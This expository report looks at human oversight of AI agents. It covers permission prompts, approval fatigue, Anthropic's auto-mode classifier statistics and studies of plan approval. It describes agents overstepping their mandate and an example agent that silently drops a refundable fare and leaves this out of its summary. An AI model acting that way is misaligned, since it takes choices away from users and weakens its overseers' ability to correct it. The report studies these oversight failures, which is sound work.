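# Human judgement and final decision authority when an AI plans, acts and adapts in real time

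## What it means for an AI to run the work while a person keeps the final say

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to do things such as run code or send messages. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes instructions in ordinary language and produces text, code or commands. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent proposes an approach, carries it out and changes course when something goes wrong. The person keeps the right to refuse, correct or stop the work. Researchers in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy study the use of this right, which they call human oversight.

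In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The overseer monitors the system by checking its behaviour and outputs against some standard, and intervenes if they find a problem, for instance by correcting an output or halting a process. To intervene, the overseer must understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have the causal influence to do it, so a stop button is not enough for someone who doesn't know what the agent is doing.

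### One trip, from goal to result

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a conference trip to Lisbon: arrive by Tuesday evening, leave on Friday, stay near the venue, spend no more than 700 euros. The agent can use a web browser, the traveller's calendar and email, and a payment card.

The agent starts by reading the conference page and the calendar, then drafts a plan with a direct flight, three nights in a hotel ten minutes' walk from the venue and a flight home at noon on Friday. The traveller could decide at this point, before the agent has spent anything. The agent then carries out the plan in small steps, such as opening an airline account, entering a passport number and paying. Software can hold back each step until the traveller clicks to allow it, so the traveller could also decide at every step.

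Then the direct flight sells out. The agent switches to a connection through Madrid, and to stay within the budget it books a non-refundable fare and a cheaper hotel across the river. A traveller who was watching could have interrupted to say that another 50 euros would be fine. Otherwise, the traveller receives an itinerary an hour later, with the right dates and a total of 688 euros, and can accept it or ask for changes, some of which now cost money. The goal didn't specify whether the fare should be refundable, so the agent decided, and the itinerary doesn't mention the refundable fare it passed over.

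### The operating-system comparison

An AI that runs the work while a person keeps the final say can be compared to an operating system, the software between a user and the machine, such as Windows or Android. The operating system divides processor time among programs, allocates memory, organizes files and handles devices, while the user works with windows and icons. Someone who saves a document, for example, doesn't choose which part of the disk will hold it.

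*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compares a system built around a language model to a computer's operating system, part by part. The language model corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that manages the hardware. The context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once, corresponds to memory, and external storage corresponds to files. Hardware tools correspond to peripheral devices, and software tools correspond to programming libraries. The user's prompts serve as commands, and agents are the applications.

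Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had already described language models in 2023 as "the kernel process of a new Operating System", a line that Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) quote in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*. He expanded on the comparison in a recorded talk that the blogger Willison (2023) recommended in *23rd November 2023*. A month before the talk, *MemGPT* (2023) had applied the comparison to memory management, with software that moved text in and out of the context window much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.

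"Operating system" has no fixed meaning in work on AI agents. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) uses it for a layer of software that manages agents' life cycle, scheduling, memory, access to tools, policy and observability. *AgentOS* (2026) proposes something closer to a replacement for the desktop, in which the user speaks or types to an "Agent Kernel" that interprets the request, splits it into tasks and coordinates several agents. The survey *OS Agents* (2025) covers agents that work an ordinary computer through its existing screens and inputs. Lin and colleagues complain that researchers disagree on whether the model is a processor, a kernel or a "reasoning kernel", and that nearly all of the literature treats the human as a boundary condition of the system. "Operating-system-style collaboration" is therefore best taken as a plain description of an arrangement in which the person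 sets the goal and the agent proposes the approach, carries it out and adapts.

The comparison is weakest on the point that matters for the person's authority. Ge and colleagues observe that a conventional operating system rests on static rules and predefined logic. Nobody needs to oversee its choice of disk sector, because a fixed rule makes that choice and no user cares which sector it picks. But whether to give up a refundable fare for a lower price depends on what the traveller wants, and in the Lisbon case that choice came up during the automated work, after the traveller had stopped looking.

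An operating system can refuse a program access to something whatever the program is trying to do, and this feature does carry over well to AI agents. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* assumes that language models are probabilistic, may be wrong and may be under an attacker's influence. It concludes that enforcement at the system's boundary has to be deterministic and that the model's reasoning has to be separable from its effects. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish a probabilistic plane, where the model works, from a deterministic one that controls it. The model may misread or disregard "no more than 700 euros" in the traveller's request, but if the card has a 700-euro limit, the bank will decline any payment above it.

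### Four steps of a decision and four places for the person

Economists had studied a similar division of labour in companies, where managers take the decisions and shareholders bear most of the gains and losses. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, broke a decision into four steps:

- initiation, the generation of proposals;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
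- implementation, the execution of what has won approval;
- monitoring, the measurement of how well the decision-makers perform, along with the rewards that follow.

Fama and Jensen use "decision management" for initiation and implementation, which the same people usually handle, and "decision control" for ratification and monitoring. They hypothesise that when the people who manage decisions do not bear a major share of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive separate management from control. A board of directors is the standard example. It ratifies and monitors the top managers' important decisions, and it can hire and fire those managers and set their pay. Auditors apply the same principle at lower levels when they advise that whoever sends out the bills should not also record the customers' payments.

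The people who bear the risk don't do everything themselves because the knowledge needed for good decisions is spread across the organisation and hard to pass on. It works better to let those who have the knowledge propose decisions and carry them out, while someone else approves and checks them to limit self-serving choices. In a small firm where one person has the knowledge and bears the risk, separating these roles gains little, and Fama and Jensen expect the owner to decide alone. A traveller who books a flight by hand is in the same position.

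When the traveller hands the booking to an agent, the decision splits as Fama and Jensen describe, with the agent handling initiation and implementation and the person keeping ratification and monitoring. The traveller bears all the consequences of a missed connection in Madrid and the agent bears none, which is when Fama and Jensen expect separate control to be worthwhile. Usage data can measure how cleanly planning and execution separate in practice. The person can ratify or monitor the agent's work at four points.

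| Placement | What the person does | Step of the decision | In the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action approval | Accepts or refuses each action before it happens, usually through a permission prompt | Ratification, one small decision at a time | Allows the card payment |
| Plan approval | Accepts, edits or refuses the proposed approach before work begins | Ratification, once, of the whole approach | Agrees to the direct flight and the nearby hotel |
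| Live supervision | Watches while the agent acts without asking, and can interrupt | Monitoring during implementation | Stops the switch to Madrid |
| Result review | Judges the finished work without examining how it was done | Monitoring after implementation | Accepts the itinerary |

The mapping is tidy only while the agent does not adapt. Each change of course is a new decision, and its initiation and implementation can happen within a second of each other. When the direct flight sold out, the agent proposed Madrid and bought the ticket without asking the traveller, who had approved only a plan with a direct flight. Action approval would have shown the traveller the Madrid payment, but a prompt to pay an airline 212 euros doesn't explain the reasons for the payment, so the traveller would have to work out what had changed in order to judge it.

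A person supervising an AI live can in principle oversee its changes of course, but only if they can keep up. In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, Wang and Lu (2025) criticised the agents of the time because many ran in command-line windows or virtual browsers, where commands went by too fast for users to follow or intervene, and because users rarely saw the reasons for a decision. Wang and Lu propose a shared record of goals, steps and past decisions that both the person and the agent can inspect and revise.

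Result review covers only part of what Fama and Jensen meant by monitoring. A board that measures its managers' performance can also ask how they reached a decision, while the traveller sees only the finished itinerary. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which stops or changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks at many cases over days or weeks and leads to a redesign or retraining of the system. A review of one finished trip comes too late for real-time oversight and is too small a sample for systemic oversight. Somebody who compared a hundred itineraries might notice that the agent chooses non-refundable bookings whenever the budget is tight.

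### Formal and real authority

A person can have the right to approve decisions without controlling what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that they barely influence. The board may be under the sway of the top executives, who in turn often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

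In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal holds the formal authority, and a subordinate (whom they call the agent) looks for a project and recommends one. The principal can always overrule the recommendation, and she does so when she knows the options herself and prefers another. When she does not know them, she accepts whatever the subordinate suggests. They show that she is right to, because some of the options would do her serious harm, and a blind pick is worse than a proposal from someone who knows the field and whose aims partly overlap with hers. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

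Leaving out what it costs her to inform herself, the principal's expected benefit is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

B is the benefit to her of the option that suits her best. E is the probability that she is informed, meaning she knows what each option is worth, and e is the probability that the agent is informed. When the agent gets its preferred option, she receives αB on average, so α measures how well the agent's choice serves her. Aghion and Tirole call α congruence, and it is greater than 0 and at most 1.

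The first term covers the case in which she is informed, so she picks her best option and gets B, whatever the agent recommended. With probability 1 − E she is not informed. If the agent is informed in that case, it proposes its favourite project, she accepts, and she gets αB on average. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead and the benefit is zero, so there is no third term.

Now put in numbers for a traveller who seldom looks into the options and an agent that nearly always does: E = 0.1 and e = 0.9. The figures are for illustration only. With a well-aligned agent, α = 0.95, the expected benefit is

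0.1·B + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95·B = 0.1·B + 0.7695·B = 0.8695·B

With α = 0.5 it is

0.1·B + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5·B = 0.1·B + 0.405·B = 0.505·B

The traveller can refuse any booking in both cases, so her formal authority is the same. Yet her expected benefit falls by about 0.36B, entirely because of the change in the agent's aims. If she had been informed nine times in ten, the same drop in α would have reduced her expected benefit from 0.9855B to 0.945B, a loss one-ninth as large. A person who is rarely informed therefore relies on α, however the approval screen is designed.

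The same expression gives the value of checking. Expected benefit rises with E at a rate of (1 − e·α)·B, and in the model the principal keeps informing herself until the gain no longer justifies more effort. With e = 0.9, the rate is 0.145B when α is 0.95 and 0.55B when α is 0.5. A more capable agent (a higher e) makes checking less worthwhile, so a sensible person checks less, and real authority moves to the agent although nobody has decided to transfer it. The person also has to choose her effort based on what she believes α to be. A traveller who believes α is 0.95 when it is 0.5 will estimate the gain from checking at about a quarter of its true value, so she will seldom check and will have few chances to discover her mistake.

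Aghion and Tirole also explain how overload and urgency push real authority downwards while formal authority stays where it is. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. The less time a decision allows, the more cursory her investigation, and if α is high enough she approves without looking. A person who runs several fast agents at once has both problems. In a footnote, they mention that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept what they receive if they wait for the documents before getting involved. Result review puts the traveller in the same position.

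When reversing a decision is costly, a result that a person leaves standing is weak evidence that she would have chosen it. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the subordinate needs no prior approval, but the principal may stop the project afterwards at a cost c. The principal then overrules the subordinate only when the gain exceeds c. If cancelling the Madrid ticket costs 90 euros, a traveller who would have paid 40 euros to avoid the connection keeps the ticket, and one who would have paid 200 cancels it. Both would have refused the ticket if asked beforehand.

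The theory is about employees, and parts of it don't apply well to AI. Much of the paper concerns initiative. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, which gives the boss a reason not to overrule him. Software has no obvious equivalent, so the argument for leaving an agent alone has to rest mainly on saving the person's time and avoiding the delay that checking causes.

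A more serious difficulty is that α is always positive in the model, which means the subordinate's favourite option may be second-best for the principal but never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Without that assumption, approving blindly is no longer safe. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal who fears one particular bad option can withhold consent until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. This requires what they call hard information, which the recipient can verify without effort, as opposed to soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. The airline's page of cancellation terms is close to hard information, whereas the agent's claim in its summary that this was the best fare available is soft.

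### Meaningful human control

Real authority concerns who controls a choice, not whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for the outcome. That question became pressing in the political debate on autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" originated. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase has since spread to many other settings. Meaningful human control is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did.

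*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control. It argues that a person's presence "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present and contributes causally, but lacks the information or the options that control requires. The paper then sets two necessary conditions for control.

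The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, an agent that always buys the first fare on the list could satisfy a traveller for a year, until she needed a ticket she could change. Tracking therefore differs from α, which is an average over outcomes and can be high for an agent that would fail in a case that has not yet come up.

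The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The condition is modelled on the drunk driver, who is unfit to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody does, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The Lisbon trip has a harmless version of this problem. The developer knows that the agent drops refundability under a tight budget but assumes that users read the fare terms, while the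 traveller takes responsibility for the booking but assumes that the agent would have mentioned a non-refundable fare.

On this account, a person can be in control without deciding anything at the moment of action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control can work at a distance, through design, training and a restricted environment. They therefore reject, as a general requirement, the human decision close in time to each attack that other writers on weapons had insisted on. They doubt, however, that existing military procedures give commanders the understanding that control at a distance would take. By the same reasoning, a traveller who answers all of an AI agent's permission prompts by reflex may lack meaningful control. She may have it without ever seeing a prompt, provided that she knows what the agent tends to do and has set the card limit accordingly.

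The account is hard to apply because it sets no threshold for how responsive a system must be. By design, it also leaves open whose reasons the system should track, whether those of the user, the designer, the legislator or someone else involved. For the trip to Lisbon, the relevant reasons might be the traveller's or those of the employer who pays for it. If they disagree about a 50-euro surcharge, the two conditions do not determine whose reasons prevail. A system can also meet both conditions while serving a bad purpose.

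## Approving every action: permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer types a request, such as finding out why a login test fails, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands on the programmer's computer until the job is done. A shell command is a line of text that tells the computer to do something, and it can start a test, delete a folder or upload a file of passwords.

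Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. It shows the pending command and runs it only if the programmer allows it. The programmer can also tell it not to ask again about a certain kind of command. Manual mode was still the default when Anthropic wrote *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which describes an agent that asked about every file write and shell command.

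Action approval looks like the strongest of the four placements. The person decides before the agent acts, so there is nothing to undo. The agent can't change course without asking, because each new command needs a new approval. Anthropic points out that the Claude Code software enforces the permission rules, so the prompt, like the card limit in the Lisbon trip, doesn't depend on the model behaving well. These protections work only if the programmer reads the command and can tell what it would do.

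### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough clicks.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Real users refuse 30 in 1,000, so they must be refusing many commands for reasons other than danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated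 approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single actions. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, and a plan does give them something to compare with what they wanted. But rejecting a plan doesn't mean the same thing as rejecting an action, because the refusal option in the plan dialog is to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Many "rejections" may therefore be requests for a second draft. Some of those users had also switched on plan mode themselves because they wanted to see a plan.

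The settings that users choose are better evidence that prompts wear people out, because changing them is a deliberate decision that the prompts aren't worth answering. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

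*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners. One interviewee said that approving by hand defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another found reading and approving each request exhausting. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the permissions questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The true share of careful readers is probably lower than reported, since respondents are likely to overstate their own care.

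*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval of every action. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files (some reports fall into both groups). A prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

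### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic directly measured attention to permission prompts in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

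The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, the automatic check Anthropic was about to use instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed only 6 that they had refused.

By subtraction, the tester and the check both caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110. Of the 116 commands that got past the check, the testers stopped 6, about 5%. If Anthropic had kept the prompts and added the check, so that every command needed both approvals, the two together would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. These numbers suggest that a person answering routine prompts catches very little that the check misses.

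Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, the prompt may have contained too little information, or they may not have expected danger.

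Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

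That comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's percentage would drop even if the harm done were the same. Users also chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model assigned the grades, rather than the people whose databases were at stake.

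The most obvious problem with the experiment is that Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The company had commercial reasons to want this result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Weeks before the figures came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic had already told Willison that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

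The set-up could also have made the human result too high or too low. Testers had nothing of their own to lose and couldn't easily recognise an odd command in an unfamiliar project, which would make them less vigilant than programmers guarding their own files. But they knew that someone was watching, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look ordinary. The exact figure of 13.6% therefore shouldn't be applied to working programmers, but the gap of 800 to 6 would remain even after a large correction.

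### Independent tests: people catch more, but danger was common

People did considerably better in two experiments by outside researchers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each from an office agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, so they caught 45%.

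In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. They were quite selective about which ones they allowed. Thirty let the agent phone the airport unasked, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

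| Study | Who answered the prompts | How common the bad requests were | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session, in some cases after more than 50 others | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The three rows differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Buying $12 of travel insurance unasked is hardly comparable to running a destructive shell command, and some of Yan's participants may have been glad of the insurance. But the pattern is consistent with people missing trouble more often when it is rare. Real permission prompts are probably closer to the first row, or beyond it.

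Hossain and colleagues also show how much a user's judgement depends on what the prompt displays. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks permission to send it to the auditor. A careful reader of that prompt would still say yes, because the recipient is approved, the file name looks harmless, and the evidence of the problem is several steps earlier.

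They compared four displays. Adding the exact details of the action to the conventional prompt cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps cut them to 32.5%. A display that combined the same facts into one statement of the consequence cut them to 24.2%, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. With the consequence statement, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 seconds for the conventional prompt, and volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. People who already resent having to click every ten seconds are unlikely to welcome a prompt that takes half a minute.

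Survey evidence from working developers supports Anthropic's central point. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers they questioned often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% approve some of its actions without close review. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 203 respondents were not a random sample and can't represent all developers, but unlike Anthropic's evidence, their answers did not come from a company selling a replacement for permission prompts.

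### Why attention fails when danger is rare

Psychologists know this problem from airport security and medicine, and call it the low-prevalence effect. People who are looking for something that rarely appears are more likely to miss it when it does. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

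Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn and lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who show it. Their targets are rare. For example, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

People can miss a target because they fail to distinguish it from everything else or because they are reluctant to report it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements, separates these causes by measuring sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from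 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change.

An invented example shows how much damage that does. Suppose the danger a reader perceives in a command averages 0 for safe commands and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A reader who refuses everything above 0.72 misses 10% of the dangerous commands and needlessly refuses 24% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold to 1.6 cuts needless refusals to 5% but increases misses to 34%. Caruso and colleagues report a similar effect in experiments, where changing prevalence alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

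Becoming stricter is not stupid. If p is the share of dangerous commands, the threshold that produces the fewest errors in this example is

1 + ½ · ln((1 − p)/p)

With p = 0.5, the formula gives a best threshold of 1. With p = 0.001, it gives 4.45, and the reader misses more than 99% of the dangerous commands while making fewer mistakes overall than any more suspicious reader would. But the formula counts a needless refusal and a wiped database as one error each. If a wiped database is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold falls back to about 1. The reader would then catch 84% of the dangerous commands but refuse 16% of the safe ones, or roughly 160 needless refusals in every 1,000 prompts, which few programmers would tolerate.

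Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback almost always confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A programmer gets similar feedback whenever an approved command runs and nothing breaks. The pooled estimate of the shift may be too high, though, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

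Another, simpler explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If that carries over to permission prompts, telling people to be more suspicious won't help much, because they aren't thinking about the prompt when it matters.

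None of these experiments involved shell commands, and reading a command differs from scanning a picture. The programmer's task is probably harder, because a knife in a bag appears in the picture the screener checks, while the prompt to send the auditor's file contained no sign of the raw invoices.

### About 7,350 prompts for each catch

No published figure says what share of real prompts is dangerous. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and suppose that people catch 13.6% of those, as the testers did. Then the number of prompts that people must answer for each dangerous command they stop is

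1,000 / 0.136 ≈ 7,350

Over those 7,350 prompts, the agent proposes about seven dangerous commands and the user approves six. A user who refuses 3% of prompts will have refused about 220 commands, one of them dangerous. Answering the prompts takes about four hours at two seconds each, or 33 hours at the 16.3 seconds that volunteers took over a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. If the catch rate is the 5% that testers managed after 50 prompts, the user catches one dangerous command per 20,000 prompts instead of one per 7,350.

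These numbers change with the assumed share of prompts that are dangerous. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a programmer answers 735 prompts for each dangerous command caught, which some people would consider reasonable to avoid losing a database. The ratio of catches to misses doesn't depend on the assumption. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the programmer in Manual mode has formal authority over every command, but the testers exercised real authority over roughly one dangerous command in seven.

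### An automatic check takes over

On 14 August 2026, a week after publishing the study, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October it announced that it would extend this default beyond programmers, to most of its Claude apps, the following week. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under American health-privacy rules.

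In auto mode, a second model checks each action before it runs. It allows routine actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If its actions keep getting blocked, the software returns to manual approval.

The check also let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and an earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If the experiment's rates held in practice, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode as under manual approval for the same number to get through. That margin is large, but agents now do more between interruptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that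 Claude works nine times longer without interruption than it did under the old default.

Anthropic could instead have asked users to set their permissions in advance. Yan tested this with 35 people, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Overall, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people asked to approve every action, but they felt no less in control than the other participants.

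For another group in the same experiment, a model handled the harmless actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. The model referred all 7 overreaching actions, along with 3 legitimate ones, and participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The rarity of overreach therefore can't fully explain why people approve it, because most of the prompts this group saw were for overreaching actions. The result also means that when an automated check refers doubtful actions to a person, those decisions are subject to the person's error rate.

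Users of auto mode keep considerable formal authority, and they exercise most of it before the work starts. Anthropic lets them switch back to Manual mode at any moment and write rules that always force a prompt for certain actions or block an action in every mode. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Users can also ask for a plan first and then choose whether to approve each edit by hand. This resembles the control at a distance that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend, but users who have never opened the settings have that control only formally.

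In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. It had conceded in an earlier post that auto mode's check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Some customers already review sensitive work by hand. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each step himself when a session touches production systems. He said that users are still ultimately responsible for what happens.

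This advice relies on the same human attention that failed in 86% of the test sessions. There is reason to expect better, because a person who switches to manual approval for a single risky hour expects trouble and has few prompts to answer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. But in Wu and colleagues' sample, the 65 developers who work on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or halt operations, reported approving without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action.

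## Approving the plan: an experiment with everyday tasks

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. A separate experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), tested whether plan approval leads to better work by having 248 people do everyday tasks with an AI agent.

### Six errands, four ways of working

Each participant got six tasks: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card debt, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a week in Japan. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to a booking service. Everything ran in a simulation, so no real money moved.

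Planning and execution were each either automatic or open to the participant's control, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants with control over the plan could rewrite, add or delete steps, and split one step into two, but they could not go back to the plan once execution had begun. Those with control over execution saw each action before it ran. They could let it proceed, tell the agent what to change, or choose an action and fill in its details themselves. If the result looked wrong, they could have the agent repeat the step.

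He and colleagues scored every plan from 1 to 5. A plan got 5 if it covered the whole request in all necessary detail, 3 if at least one step pointed to the wrong action, and 2 if it broke a format rule, for example by putting two actions in one step. Execution accuracy was the share of runs that ended correctly. Harmless extras, such as an additional flight search, didn't count against it.

Participants also said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Their trust in the execution counted as calibrated if it matched whether the result was correct.

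| What the participant controlled | Plan quality | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results | Calibrated trust in the execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 51% | 54% | 66% |
| Execution | 3.8 | 50% | 53% | 65% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 50% | 47% | 64% |
| Both | 3.7 | 50% | 56% | 65% |

The last column excludes cases in which a participant had made the plan worse. The only statistically reliable difference between these averages is the drop in plan quality with user editing. But the averages hide large effects in opposite directions, which appear in the share of correct results for each task.

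| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Controlled nothing | Controlled execution | Controlled the plan | Controlled both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

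The currency plan put two exchanges into a single step, but the software made only one action from each step, so one exchange never happened. Participants who controlled only the execution could not fix this, because they could correct only the actions the agent proposed, and it never proposed the missing one. The only way to fix the problem was to edit the plan, and about one in nine participants managed to do so. The ability to add a missing action is an advantage of plan approval over action approval, though few participants used it here.

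The plan for the Japan task was faultless, but when carrying it out, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Giving people control over the plan didn't prevent this. Control over execution raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most people who could have stopped the wrong choice still let it through.

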